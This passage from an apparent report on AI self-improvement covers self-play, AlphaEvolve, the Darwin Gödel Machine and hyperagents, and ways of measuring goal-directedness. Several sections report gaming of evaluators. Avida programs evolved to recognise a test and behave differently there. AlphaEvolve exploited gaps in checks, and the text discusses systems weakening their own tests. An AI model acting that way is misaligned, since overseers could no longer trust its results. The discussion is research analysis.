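Interaction found replicators faster than uniform random sampling, but much more slowly than sampling from a suitable mix of bytes. The best mix also beat interaction when the researchers only mutated existing programs, at rates similar to those in the soup. They had chosen the mix knowing how the language works, so the comparison favors random search. But it shows that a replicator in this system is simple enough to find by luck. A replicator still needs interaction to spread. Selection begins when it starts spreading, because a program that makes more copies becomes more common even if nobody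 scores the programs.

### Opponents that improve

When opponents adapt to each other, the task stays difficult without anyone writing harder versions. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, another Avida study, attributes complex traits to this mutual adaptation.

Chess ratings show why the effect is useful. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

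1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Self-play, in which a system trains against itself or its earlier versions, acts as a curriculum because the opponent improves along with the system. A program 800 Elo points stronger than its opponent scores about 99 per cent. If there are no draws, each result carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average, because the program nearly always wins. Against a copy of itself, it scores 50 per cent however strong it gets, and each result carries a full bit. Self-play doesn't guarantee progress, though. In rock-paper-scissors, a player could switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version every time without getting any better.

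*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by self-play. Its designers gave it the rules but no human games. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the moves the search selected, and its estimates closer to the final results. The better network then improves the search, which provides better moves to learn from. Even random play sometimes ends in checkmate, so the first games already provide some wins and losses.

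AlphaZero became stronger than the leading earlier programs in all three games, although *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that AlphaZero only slightly outperformed its predecessor AlphaGo Zero in Go. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. It made up for the smaller search by having learned which positions were worth examining, knowledge that nobody had programmed. This is strong evidence that selection can take a system from random behaviour to superhuman skill, at least where a computer can simulate the task exactly and determine who won.

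Self-play can also produce a series of different strategies. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them, but neither team earned any for using objects.

| Strategy | Episodes of training |
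|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | about 25 million |
| Seekers climb over the walls using ramps | between 25 and 132 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps out of reach | about 132 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes ("box surfing") | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes in advance | after 380 million |

KDnuggets' *OpenAI Tried to Train AI Agents to Play Hide-And-Seek* (2019) gives the count for shelters, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI and DeepMind teach AI to work as a team* gives the counts for locked ramps and box surfing. The counts are a rough guide to when each behavior appears, because the timing depends on the training settings.

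Each strategy made the previous one less effective and so created a new problem for the other team. The researchers had expected chasing and forts, but according to Quanta Magazine they did not foresee box surfing, which relied on a quirk of the simulation that let a player move a box while standing on it. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that the team had not known the environment allowed some of these strategies. The sequence is good evidence that self-play can produce abilities nobody specified, but it ended after six stages. Training also took an enormous number of episodes for such simple tool use.

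### Language models that set their own problems

Unlike a game, general reasoning has no opponent and no defined end, so researchers have tried to recreate the curriculum of self-play by having a language model write problems for itself. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes short Python programs with inputs, and a computer runs them to get the correct outputs. The solver then has to predict an output, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct a program from examples. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts at a problem, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, except that the reward is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. For example, a problem solved in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75.

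The models improved on standard tests of code and mathematics, although this stage of training used no human-written problems. The average score rose from 35.0 to 40.7 per cent for a model with 3 billion weights, from 40.2 to 50.4 for one with 7 billion, and from 40.1 to 53.3 for one with 14 billion. The smallest model seemed to level off on tasks like those it had practised, while the larger two kept improving beyond 200 training steps.

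"Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the models had already learned a lot of code and mathematics in pre-training. Zhao and colleagues gave each model a single attempt per test question, so the scores can't show whether the models gained new abilities or became more reliable at what they could already do.

Later work has examined why such training stalls. R-Zero, another proposer-solver system, has no program to check answers and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero's performance typically levels off or falls after three rounds, and that a method that keeps the problems more varied produced gains over five. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that this training differs from self-play in games because the rules of a game such as chess determine who has won, while nothing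 comparable checks a question in ordinary language.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Survive or Collapse* by separately varying the rewards and the filter on new problems. They trained a model with four billion weights to predict the output of Python programs it had written. The filter accepted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a simplified language in which every accepted program has exactly one answer. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

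| Basis of the rewards | Filter | Python | Simplified language |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | – | 14 | 53 |
| real program output | on | 71 | 61 |
| the model's own answers | on | 67 | 60 |
| real program output | off | 0.2 | 50 |
| the model's own answers | off | 0.7 | 18 |

A solver rewarded for agreeing with its other attempts gets full reward even when all of them give the same wrong answer. With rewards based on real output but without the filter, the proposer writes programs whose output changes from run to run, so there is no right answer to learn. The simplified language doesn't allow such programs, and training with real output did no great harm there.

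The filter prevented collapse, but the model still stopped learning at about step 440. It had learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems. By the end, fewer than 1 per cent of its proposals were suitable for training. Letting some of the rejected programs through the filter didn't help.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause of stagnation in much longer runs. A model with 7 billion weights, the solver, tried to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in the formal language Lean. For each statement the solver had not proved, a problem-setting model wrote an easier, related one. When the problem-setter's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, it learned to write long, convoluted statements. Over 80 per cent of them had conclusions whose parts were joined by "or", compared with under 10 per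 cent of the original statements. They were difficult but taught the solver little. Chess is different because making things difficult for an opponent is part of playing well.

To prevent this, the researchers added a guide, a copy of the starting model that scored each new problem for relevance and clarity. A curve fitted to the results predicts that the full method would eventually solve 67.1 per cent of the statements, compared with 65.5 per cent without the guide. The difference is small, given that the predicted limit moved by 1.1 per cent when the researchers left out half the data. Self-play has a clearer advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, whose predicted limit was 7 per cent lower. The trained model proved more statements than a related model with 671 billion weights, but the larger model had only four attempts per statement. The smaller one had made 6.3 million attempts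 during training, including those on invented problems, or about 1,900 for each statement.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) notes that most proposer-solver systems still report early plateaus. Newer methods change different parts of the loop. *J-Zero* (2026) also trains the judge that scores answers, because a fixed judge may limit how far the solver can improve. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) creates new problems by altering existing ones instead of using a trained problem-setter. Neither change ensures that the solver can keep learning from new problems. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that when there is nothing left to learn from them, further training amounts to self-distillation, in which a model only learns to imitate itself.

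### High scores that nobody intended

Selection favors whatever scores well, even if it isn't what the designers intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, collects researchers' first-hand accounts of this. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed over the ground, expecting them to walk or crawl. Some became tall, stiff towers that fell over at the start of the test and moved fast while falling. In another case, an evolutionary algorithm had to repair a faulty sorting program, but the tests checked only that the output was in order. The algorithm produced a program that passed by returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

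Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made programs in Avida copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test from its inputs and stop copying themselves there, then copied quickly in the main population. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, programs evolved that used their faster behaviour only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test by chance. This behaviour resembles deliberate deception but could evolve without a plan, because the test deleted programs that copied faster during it and kept those that happened not to.

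The collection shows that a simple program can exploit a gap in a test without understanding it. It can't show how often this happens, because people tend to remember and report the surprising cases. A later section covers reward hacking in current AI models.

### What the designers supplied

In all these experiments, people chose the basic operations, and that choice could determine the outcome. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and nearly every soup produced replicators within 1,000 rounds. They also tried SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, and the shortest replicator they could write for it took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version. Replicators they placed in these soups by hand often took over, but none arose from random code, even after billions of program runs.

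People also decided how the score would change as a system improved. In Avida the rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine functions gets 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times the processor time of an equally long program that performs none. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems, looked for flaws and rewrote their guide's instructions so that flawed problems got lower scores. The final system generated its own problems, and the guide scored them by criteria that people had chosen.

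The environment limited what the agents could discover. The hiders could build forts because the designers had given them boxes they could move and lock. Designers also supplied a lot of computing power. The hide-and-seek teams needed about 34 hours to reach the ramp-locking stage, and they could play 132 million episodes in that time only because the game took little computing to simulate. Bailey and colleagues generated over 6 billion tokens to work on about 3,300 statements.

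Lean also made their task easier because it can automatically check any attempted proof of a statement the problem-setter writes. They point out that a problem-setter for robots would have to invent a goal, a simulated world to attempt it in and a rule for scoring the result.

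## Whether improvement by selection can be open-ended

Agents playing hide-and-seek developed six stages of strategy and then nothing new, and most language models that write their own problems soon run out of useful ones. Biological evolution, by contrast, has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Researchers call such a process open-ended, and they have tried to define the term precisely so that they can look for the same property in machines.

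### A definition that depends on the observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, start from an observer who watches a system produce one artifact after another. The artifacts can be organisms, game strategies, theorems or anything else. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later one, number T, and ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable:

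Novel: for all t < T there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnable: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

E means the average over any randomness. The first condition requires that, for an observer with fixed experience, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. The second requires that more experience make any given later artifact easier to predict. Suppose that someone who has seen ten aircraft designs has an expected error of 4 in predicting the twentieth and 6 in predicting the thirtieth, which fits the first condition. If seeing five more designs lowers the expected error on the twentieth to 3, that fits the second.

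White noise on a television screen fails the first condition. All the frames come from the same distribution, so an observer with any fixed amount of experience expects to predict each frame equally badly. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second, because the earlier channels carry no information about the next one.

A chess engine that has stopped improving isn't open-ended, for the same reason that white noise isn't. It may never play the same game twice, but all its games come from one fixed way of playing. An engine that is still learning can be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, as open-ended for human experts because successive versions kept finding winning moves that the experts thought unlikely, and the experts could improve by studying them. They also call it narrow, since self-play at Go can't by itself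 lead to discoveries in science.

Biological evolution fits the idea well. A biologist who knew only fish would predict birds badly, but would do better after studying reptiles. Taken literally, however, the second condition is too strict even for evolution. It requires every additional species to make every later one easier to predict, and studying another species of beetle probably wouldn't help a biologist predict whales. The first condition covers an unlimited future, so no record of the past can show that it holds.

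A growing library of mathematics counts as open-ended for a reader who can keep up, because new theorems use definitions that earlier ones introduced. A program could add true sums such as 58 + 91 = 149 to a library forever, but that library would not be open-ended, because the sums are easy to predict. A longer history stops helping once the reader forgets earlier material. For example, someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder to follow. Since people choose what to add, any open-endedness belongs to the library and its contributors together.

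Because of limits like these, Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a pool of 25 billion task variants in a simulated world. It kept acquiring new skills for about a month and then began to level off, because the tasks were not varied enough and its network was too small.

The definition doesn't mention power or usefulness. A system could meet it by designing increasingly unusual wallpaper, and could fail to meet it despite getting steadily better at one fixed task for years. The argument for concern depends on abilities that keep growing, which is a different property, though the two may well have similar requirements.

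### Keeping variants that are not the best

The obvious way to keep improving is to build on the best variant so far. In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published experiments with simulated robots in a maze where this works badly. Selection for closeness to the exit drives the robots into dead ends that lie near the exit, and any robot that backs out scores worse. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit. It describes each robot by where it ends up and scores it by its average distance from the k most similar robots, μ₁ to μₖ, among the current population and an archive of earlier ones:

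ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Novelty search gives a robot a low score for ending in a dead end that many others have already reached, so selection favours robots that go somewhere else. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when robots were selected for closeness to the exit. The walls help novelty search by limiting where a robot can end up, whereas in a very large space most new outcomes are useless.

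POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley published in 2019, keeps a collection of problems and their solutions. The problems are obstacle courses, and the solutions are controllers for a two-legged walker. POET makes new courses by altering existing ones, discards those that are far too easy or too hard for the current controllers, and gives priority to those least like earlier courses. An evolution strategy trains each controller on its own course. POET also periodically tries controllers on each other's courses and replaces a course's controller if another does better there.

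In one run of POET, the walker on flat ground settled into a gait with one knee close to the floor. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. POET later moved a descendant of that copy back to the flat course, where it walked upright and did better than the original. If the search had kept only the best walker for flat ground, there would have been no reason to try the stumps. But POET had only a few kinds of obstacle to use, so it too would eventually have run out of new courses.

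### Language models as a source of variation

Lehman and Stanley's robots and the POET walkers varied by random mutation, but a language model can propose program changes that already make some sense. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a Google DeepMind system that works this way. The user supplies a first program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The system draws a parent and a few other programs from a database, puts them into a prompt with their scores, and asks a language model to edit the parent. It then runs the edited program and stores promising results for later rounds. It can run easy tests first, so that a broken program wastes little computing time.

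The database also keeps programs that are not the best. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two methods for this. One divides the population into islands that evolve mostly separately. The other, MAP-Elites, groups programs by traits such as length and keeps the best in each group, so a long program competes mainly with other long ones.

In mathematics, the evolved program is often itself a search method. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best mathematical object found so far. One slow call to the language model could produce a program that ran millions of trials, each taking little computation.

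AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The schoolbook method multiplies individual numbers 64 times. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Applied repeatedly to matrices of size 1,024, AlphaEvolve's method uses about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's, since (48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying out the formulas. Other researchers have since removed the need for complex numbers, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version for any number system that allows halving.

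According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes tested, matched it for 38 and did worse for two. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues report that it matched the best known construction about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time. These successes don't seem to depend on Google's own language models, since the open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

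Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and published the failures too. They judged it good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long, and probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. Hints also made a large difference. On one problem in finite geometry, it fell well short of the best known construction until they told it what size was possible. It then found several constructions of that size, though they hadn't told it how.

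#### Searching for better AI components

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to design parts of AI systems, but added a store of notes from research papers and had a language model analyse each experiment to inform later rounds. In one project, the system redesigned attention, the component a language model uses to relate different parts of a text. It started from DeltaNet, a human design that needs computation only in proportion to the length of the text. Over 1,773 rounds, it found 105 designs that beat DeltaNet in medium-sized tests, and the researchers trained five of these at a larger scale.

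The best of the five averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet across all benchmarks, while Mamba2, a recent human design, gained 0.34. But the best design gained 1.52 points on the benchmarks used in the search and only 0.25 on the held-out ones, so some of its improvement probably comes from fitting the benchmarks used in the search. Xu and colleagues also traced where the ideas came from. About half of all designs drew on the research notes, 38 per cent drew on the system's own earlier experiments, and 10 per cent were new. Among the 105 successful designs, less than 7 per cent were new.

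The system also wrote variants of GRPO. A model with 14 billion weights scored 31.7 per cent on AIME 2024 after training with the best variant, compared with 20.0 per cent after ordinary GRPO, a difference of three or four problems out of 30. The system's rules for cleaning pre-training text raised a smaller model's average over 18 benchmarks from 40.2 to 44.1 per cent. The largest gains came on multiple-choice tests where the comparison model scored barely above chance.

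Better attention mechanisms, cleaner training text and better training algorithms could all produce a stronger language model. But Xu and colleagues did not use these improvements to train the model that ran the search, so their experiments don't show a search that speeds itself up.

### Agents that edit their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system begins with one coding agent, a short Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent analyses its own test results, proposes a new feature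 and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy then attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores poorly.

On SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real Python software, the first agent solved 20.0 per cent of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The 30.7 per cent figure is more reliable because it comes from the full benchmark. The same agent had scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to choose among agents, but the top score among 80 agents is usually partly due to luck.

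Two experiments tested the design. In one, the system kept no archive and always built on the newest working agent, so a single bad change held back all later agents. In the other, the first agent made all the changes, so agents that had become better at coding never applied that skill to their own code. Progress in this experiment was quick at first and then slowed. The archive also mattered in the main run, where performance fell twice along the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent.

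The evolved code ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet during evolution, but it also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of a SWE-bench sample, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original code. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, a much smaller gain over the original agent's 20.0 per cent.

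The new features included finer editing tools and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has a language model choose the best. The second uses more computing and does not change the model. A run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further improvement.

### Getting better at improving

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. Getting better at an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, would not have this effect. Even a coding agent with a high score may not produce descendants that perform well. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how productive an agent's whole clade is, meaning the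 agent and all its descendants.

*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) objected that existing self-improving agents mostly follow a loop that people designed and that the agent can't change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made part of that loop editable. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. In the main experiment, hyperagents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers and wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to move. The table shows median scores over five runs on tasks the system had not seen.

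| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent can't change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored 0.0 in the middle column because it didn't give its answer in the required format. If acceptances and rejections were about equally common, random guesses in that format would score about 0.5, so much of the rise to 0.710 would come from using the right format. The full system's lead over the version adapted by hand is not statistically significant, although the full system needed no adaptation by hand.

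A further experiment separately measured the ability to improve. The researchers took hyperagents from these runs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to build an agent for a new task, which was to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The score rose by 0.630. With the original meta agent, it didn't rise in the median run. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. The gain therefore came mostly from skill at making changes. The evolved programs had acquired a record of each generation's scores and a memory for notes, including one that generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh.

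The experienced hyperagents' head start is the best evidence here that a system's ability to improve can itself improve, but the advantage didn't last. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 on the grading task and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. Gains were also smaller when the system started with a strong existing grader built by experts, whose accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent.

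Suppose the first round of changes adds 10 points, and each later round adds f times as much as the one before. The factor f combines two effects, since the system becomes better at finding improvements while the remaining improvements become harder to find. If f is below 1, the total gain never exceeds 10/(1 − f), which is 20 points when f is 0.5 and 100 points when f is 0.9. The total grows without limit only if f stays at 1 or above. The grading experiment shows that the system becomes better at finding improvements, but it doesn't show that this outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding them.

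*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls hyperagents "fully open-ended", but Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. They give the fixed set of tasks as one limitation. A system can at most solve every task in such a set.

Circle packing, a common test for these systems, shows that a faster search can end at nearly the same result. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 2.6359. ASI-Evolve reached 2.6360 in 17 rounds, and another system took 89 rounds to get the same score. Presumably little or no further improvement is possible. ASI-Evolve took 79 rounds when it used MAP-Elites to preserve variety, and was faster when it concentrated on high-scoring candidates. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the research notes, which had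 already pointed the search in a good direction. Preserving unusual candidates is probably most useful when nobody knows which directions are promising.

### An evaluator that stays valid

These systems differ in which parts could change, but the language model's weights and the test stayed fixed in all the main experiments.

| System | What it could change | What people fixed | Where gains carried over |
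|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | programs, and optionally its prompts | weights, problem, evaluator | some constructions worked for all sizes |
| ASI-Evolve | designs for attention, data and training | weights, tasks, evaluators | held-out benchmarks, but less |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's code | weights, benchmarks, archive rules | other models, benchmarks and programming languages |
| Hyperagents | the agent's code and the meta agent | weights, tasks, evaluators, choice of parents | a new task, as a head start |

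The main obstacle to training new weights is cost, and *Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents* names such training as a next step. Building a reliable evaluator is harder, because selection helps only while a higher score means a better candidate, and a successful search keeps producing candidates that the evaluator's author never considered.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited gaps in their checks even on mathematical problems. For example, a quick program may test whether a function is never negative by checking only certain points, and a search can then find a function that dips below zero between them. One remedy is to verify the winning solution separately. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a new bound on how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow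 with their size. AlphaEvolve searched with ordinary rounded numbers, and a second program then checked the result in exact fractions, so rounding errors could not have produced it.

An evaluator must also guide the search. In a problem that required every cylinder to touch all the others, scoring the distances between cylinders worked better than counting the pairs that touched, for the same reason that partial credit helped in Avida. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference may be that Georgiev and colleagues took their 67 problems from the mathematical literature, and most were already stated as finding a bound on some number.

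An evaluator that uses human judgement as its standard can work well for weak candidates and fail for strong ones. For example, the paper-decision task rewards agreement with conference decisions. At first, more agreement probably means better judgement. But an agent that judged papers better than the reviewers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them, and selection would remove it.

If a system can revise its own evaluator, the easiest way for it to raise its score is to make the test easier. Zhang and colleagues kept their evaluator fixed, for safety and to keep the experiments stable, but they suggest that future versions could generate new tasks as the agents improve. The system would then need a way to check that the new tasks are still worth solving, which was difficult for self-play in Lean because it produced convoluted statements. An accurate benchmark can also be incomplete,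 and Zhang and colleagues warn that if it doesn't cover safety, repeated self-modification could amplify unwanted behaviour from one generation to the next. A later section covers changes in goals.

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to an evaluator that stays valid, because it applies the same rules to every proof, however strange. Few fields outside mathematics have anything like it. Novikov and colleagues limited AlphaEvolve to problems that a program can score, which excludes problems that need manual experiments. For those problems, a system that proposes candidates faster still has to wait for somebody to test them.

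## What goal-directed behaviour is and how it is measured

The experiments so far mostly concern abilities. Whether selection also produces systems that pursue goals depends partly on what counts as pursuing a goal. Researchers use at least four accounts of goal-directedness, which conflict even over whether ordinary systems have goals, such as a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees or a chess program that wins games.

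### Four accounts

The feedback account dates from 1943, when Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that purpose can be a mechanical property. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) summarises a goal-directed system as one that senses the gap between its current state and a target state and acts to reduce it. Observers can look for the system correcting departures from the target. For example, if someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat turns the heating on. Dias Ferreira points out that feedback explains how a system pursues a target that is already active, but not how it chooses between targets.

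The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, in which we can attribute beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For example, someone who has never seen a chess program's code can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win. Better prediction is the evidence for attributing that desire, even if nothing inside the program resembles a belief or a desire.

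The mechanistic account requires the system to contain a representation of outcomes that guides its choices. The definition of an optimiser in the first section is a strict version of this account because it also requires an internal search. Researchers look for evidence by examining how the system works, and they must show that the representation affects its behaviour. If altering the representation does not change the behaviour, they have not found a goal.

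Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a causal test of whether a system would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. In their main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the experimenters made the mouse slip 75 per cent of the time, choosing left would become the better option. A mouse that wants cheese would learn to switch, while one with a habit of going right would not. The test is fair only if the mouse can find out about the change.

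### Five test cases

The table applies the four accounts to five systems, with the language model in two conditions. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat themselves, but the other verdicts come from applying the definitions to new cases, and some are debatable.

| System | Feedback | Intentional stance | Mechanistic | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | little gain | no | no |
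| Bacterium | yes | some gain | probably not | mostly no |
| Lookup table of perfect chess moves | unclear | large gain | no | no |
| Chess engine | unclear | large gain | yes | yes, if it gets the new rules |
| Language model without a task | no | little gain | unclear | unclear |
| Language model with a task and tools | yes | large gain | unclear | often, if it can learn of the change |

A thermostat stores a target temperature but does not compare the results of different actions, and a simple mechanical description predicts everything it does. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in cold weather and make the room colder. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning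 the same way, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, whereas a finished policy with frozen weights generally can't adapt. A selection process can therefore meet the causal test even if none of the systems it produces do.

A bacterium finds food by changing direction less often when it senses that the concentration of a nutrient is rising as it swims. This corrects its course without any apparent representation of where the food is. If the nutrient became poisonous, an individual bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, though selection might change the response over many generations.

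The lookup table is an imaginary list of the best move in every possible chess position. Real tables of this kind exist for endings with seven pieces or fewer. Suppose that a chess engine always chooses the same moves as the table. Nobody could tell them apart by watching ordinary games, so the intentional stance applies equally to both. The engine examines possible moves and scores the positions they lead to, while the table contains only positions and answers. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, an engine given the new rules would search for a different ending, but the table would keep giving the old moves. It is unclear whether either system counts as goal-directed under the feedback account. Both respond to every reply with a move that leads back towards a win, but the table contains nothing that measures how far away the win is.

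A language model without a task continues whatever text it receives. Saying that its goal is to produce plausible text predicts nothing beyond what "it produces likely next tokens" already does. If a user tells the same model to repair a program and gives it a tool for running tests, it can run the tests, read the errors, edit the code and try again. An observer can predict much of this behaviour by assuming that the model's goal is to make the tests pass. The weights are the same in both cases, so the goal-directedness belongs to the model together with its prompt and tools.

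The causal test is also hard to apply to the model. Its weights are frozen, like those of a finished policy, but if the prompt warns that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, the model can stop using the command immediately. The result of the test depends on whether we describe this as a new policy or as the same policy responding to new input.

The working definition in the first section requires both successful prediction and adjustment to changed circumstances. The chess table meets the first requirement but not the second, at least when its makers did not foresee the change.

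### Putting a number on predictive gain

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares how well two hypotheses predict a system's choices: that the system is pursuing a stated goal, and that it is choosing at random. For a goal with utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome, the score of a policy π is

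MEG(π) = max E[ Σ (log p(d | s) − log(1/n)) ]

Here d is a decision, s is what the system observed and n is the number of available actions. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E is the average under the system's actual behaviour. The maximum is over a family of predictors p. For each average level of success at the goal, the family contains the most random behaviour that achieves it, so each predictor is based only on a goal and a level of competence. With a single decision, p is proportional to exp(β · U), where U is the expected utility of the action. If β is zero, p gives every action the same probability, and if β is very large, p gives the best action a probability close to one.

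For example, suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best predictor gives this choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log score is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, and one that chooses at random has a MEG of zero.

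MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the strength of the evidence for a goal over chance. A score of 0.69 favours the goal hypothesis by a factor of 2 (e^0.69), so ten such choices favour it by a factor of about 1,000. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence. In a simulated world with a cliff and gusts of wind, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was three squares long, because there were more ways to succeed by accident.

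The measure compares behaviour with random behaviour, so it doesn't distinguish a planner from a reflex, and the chess table and the engine would get the same score. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, but giving behaviour that does worse than chance a negative score would fix this.

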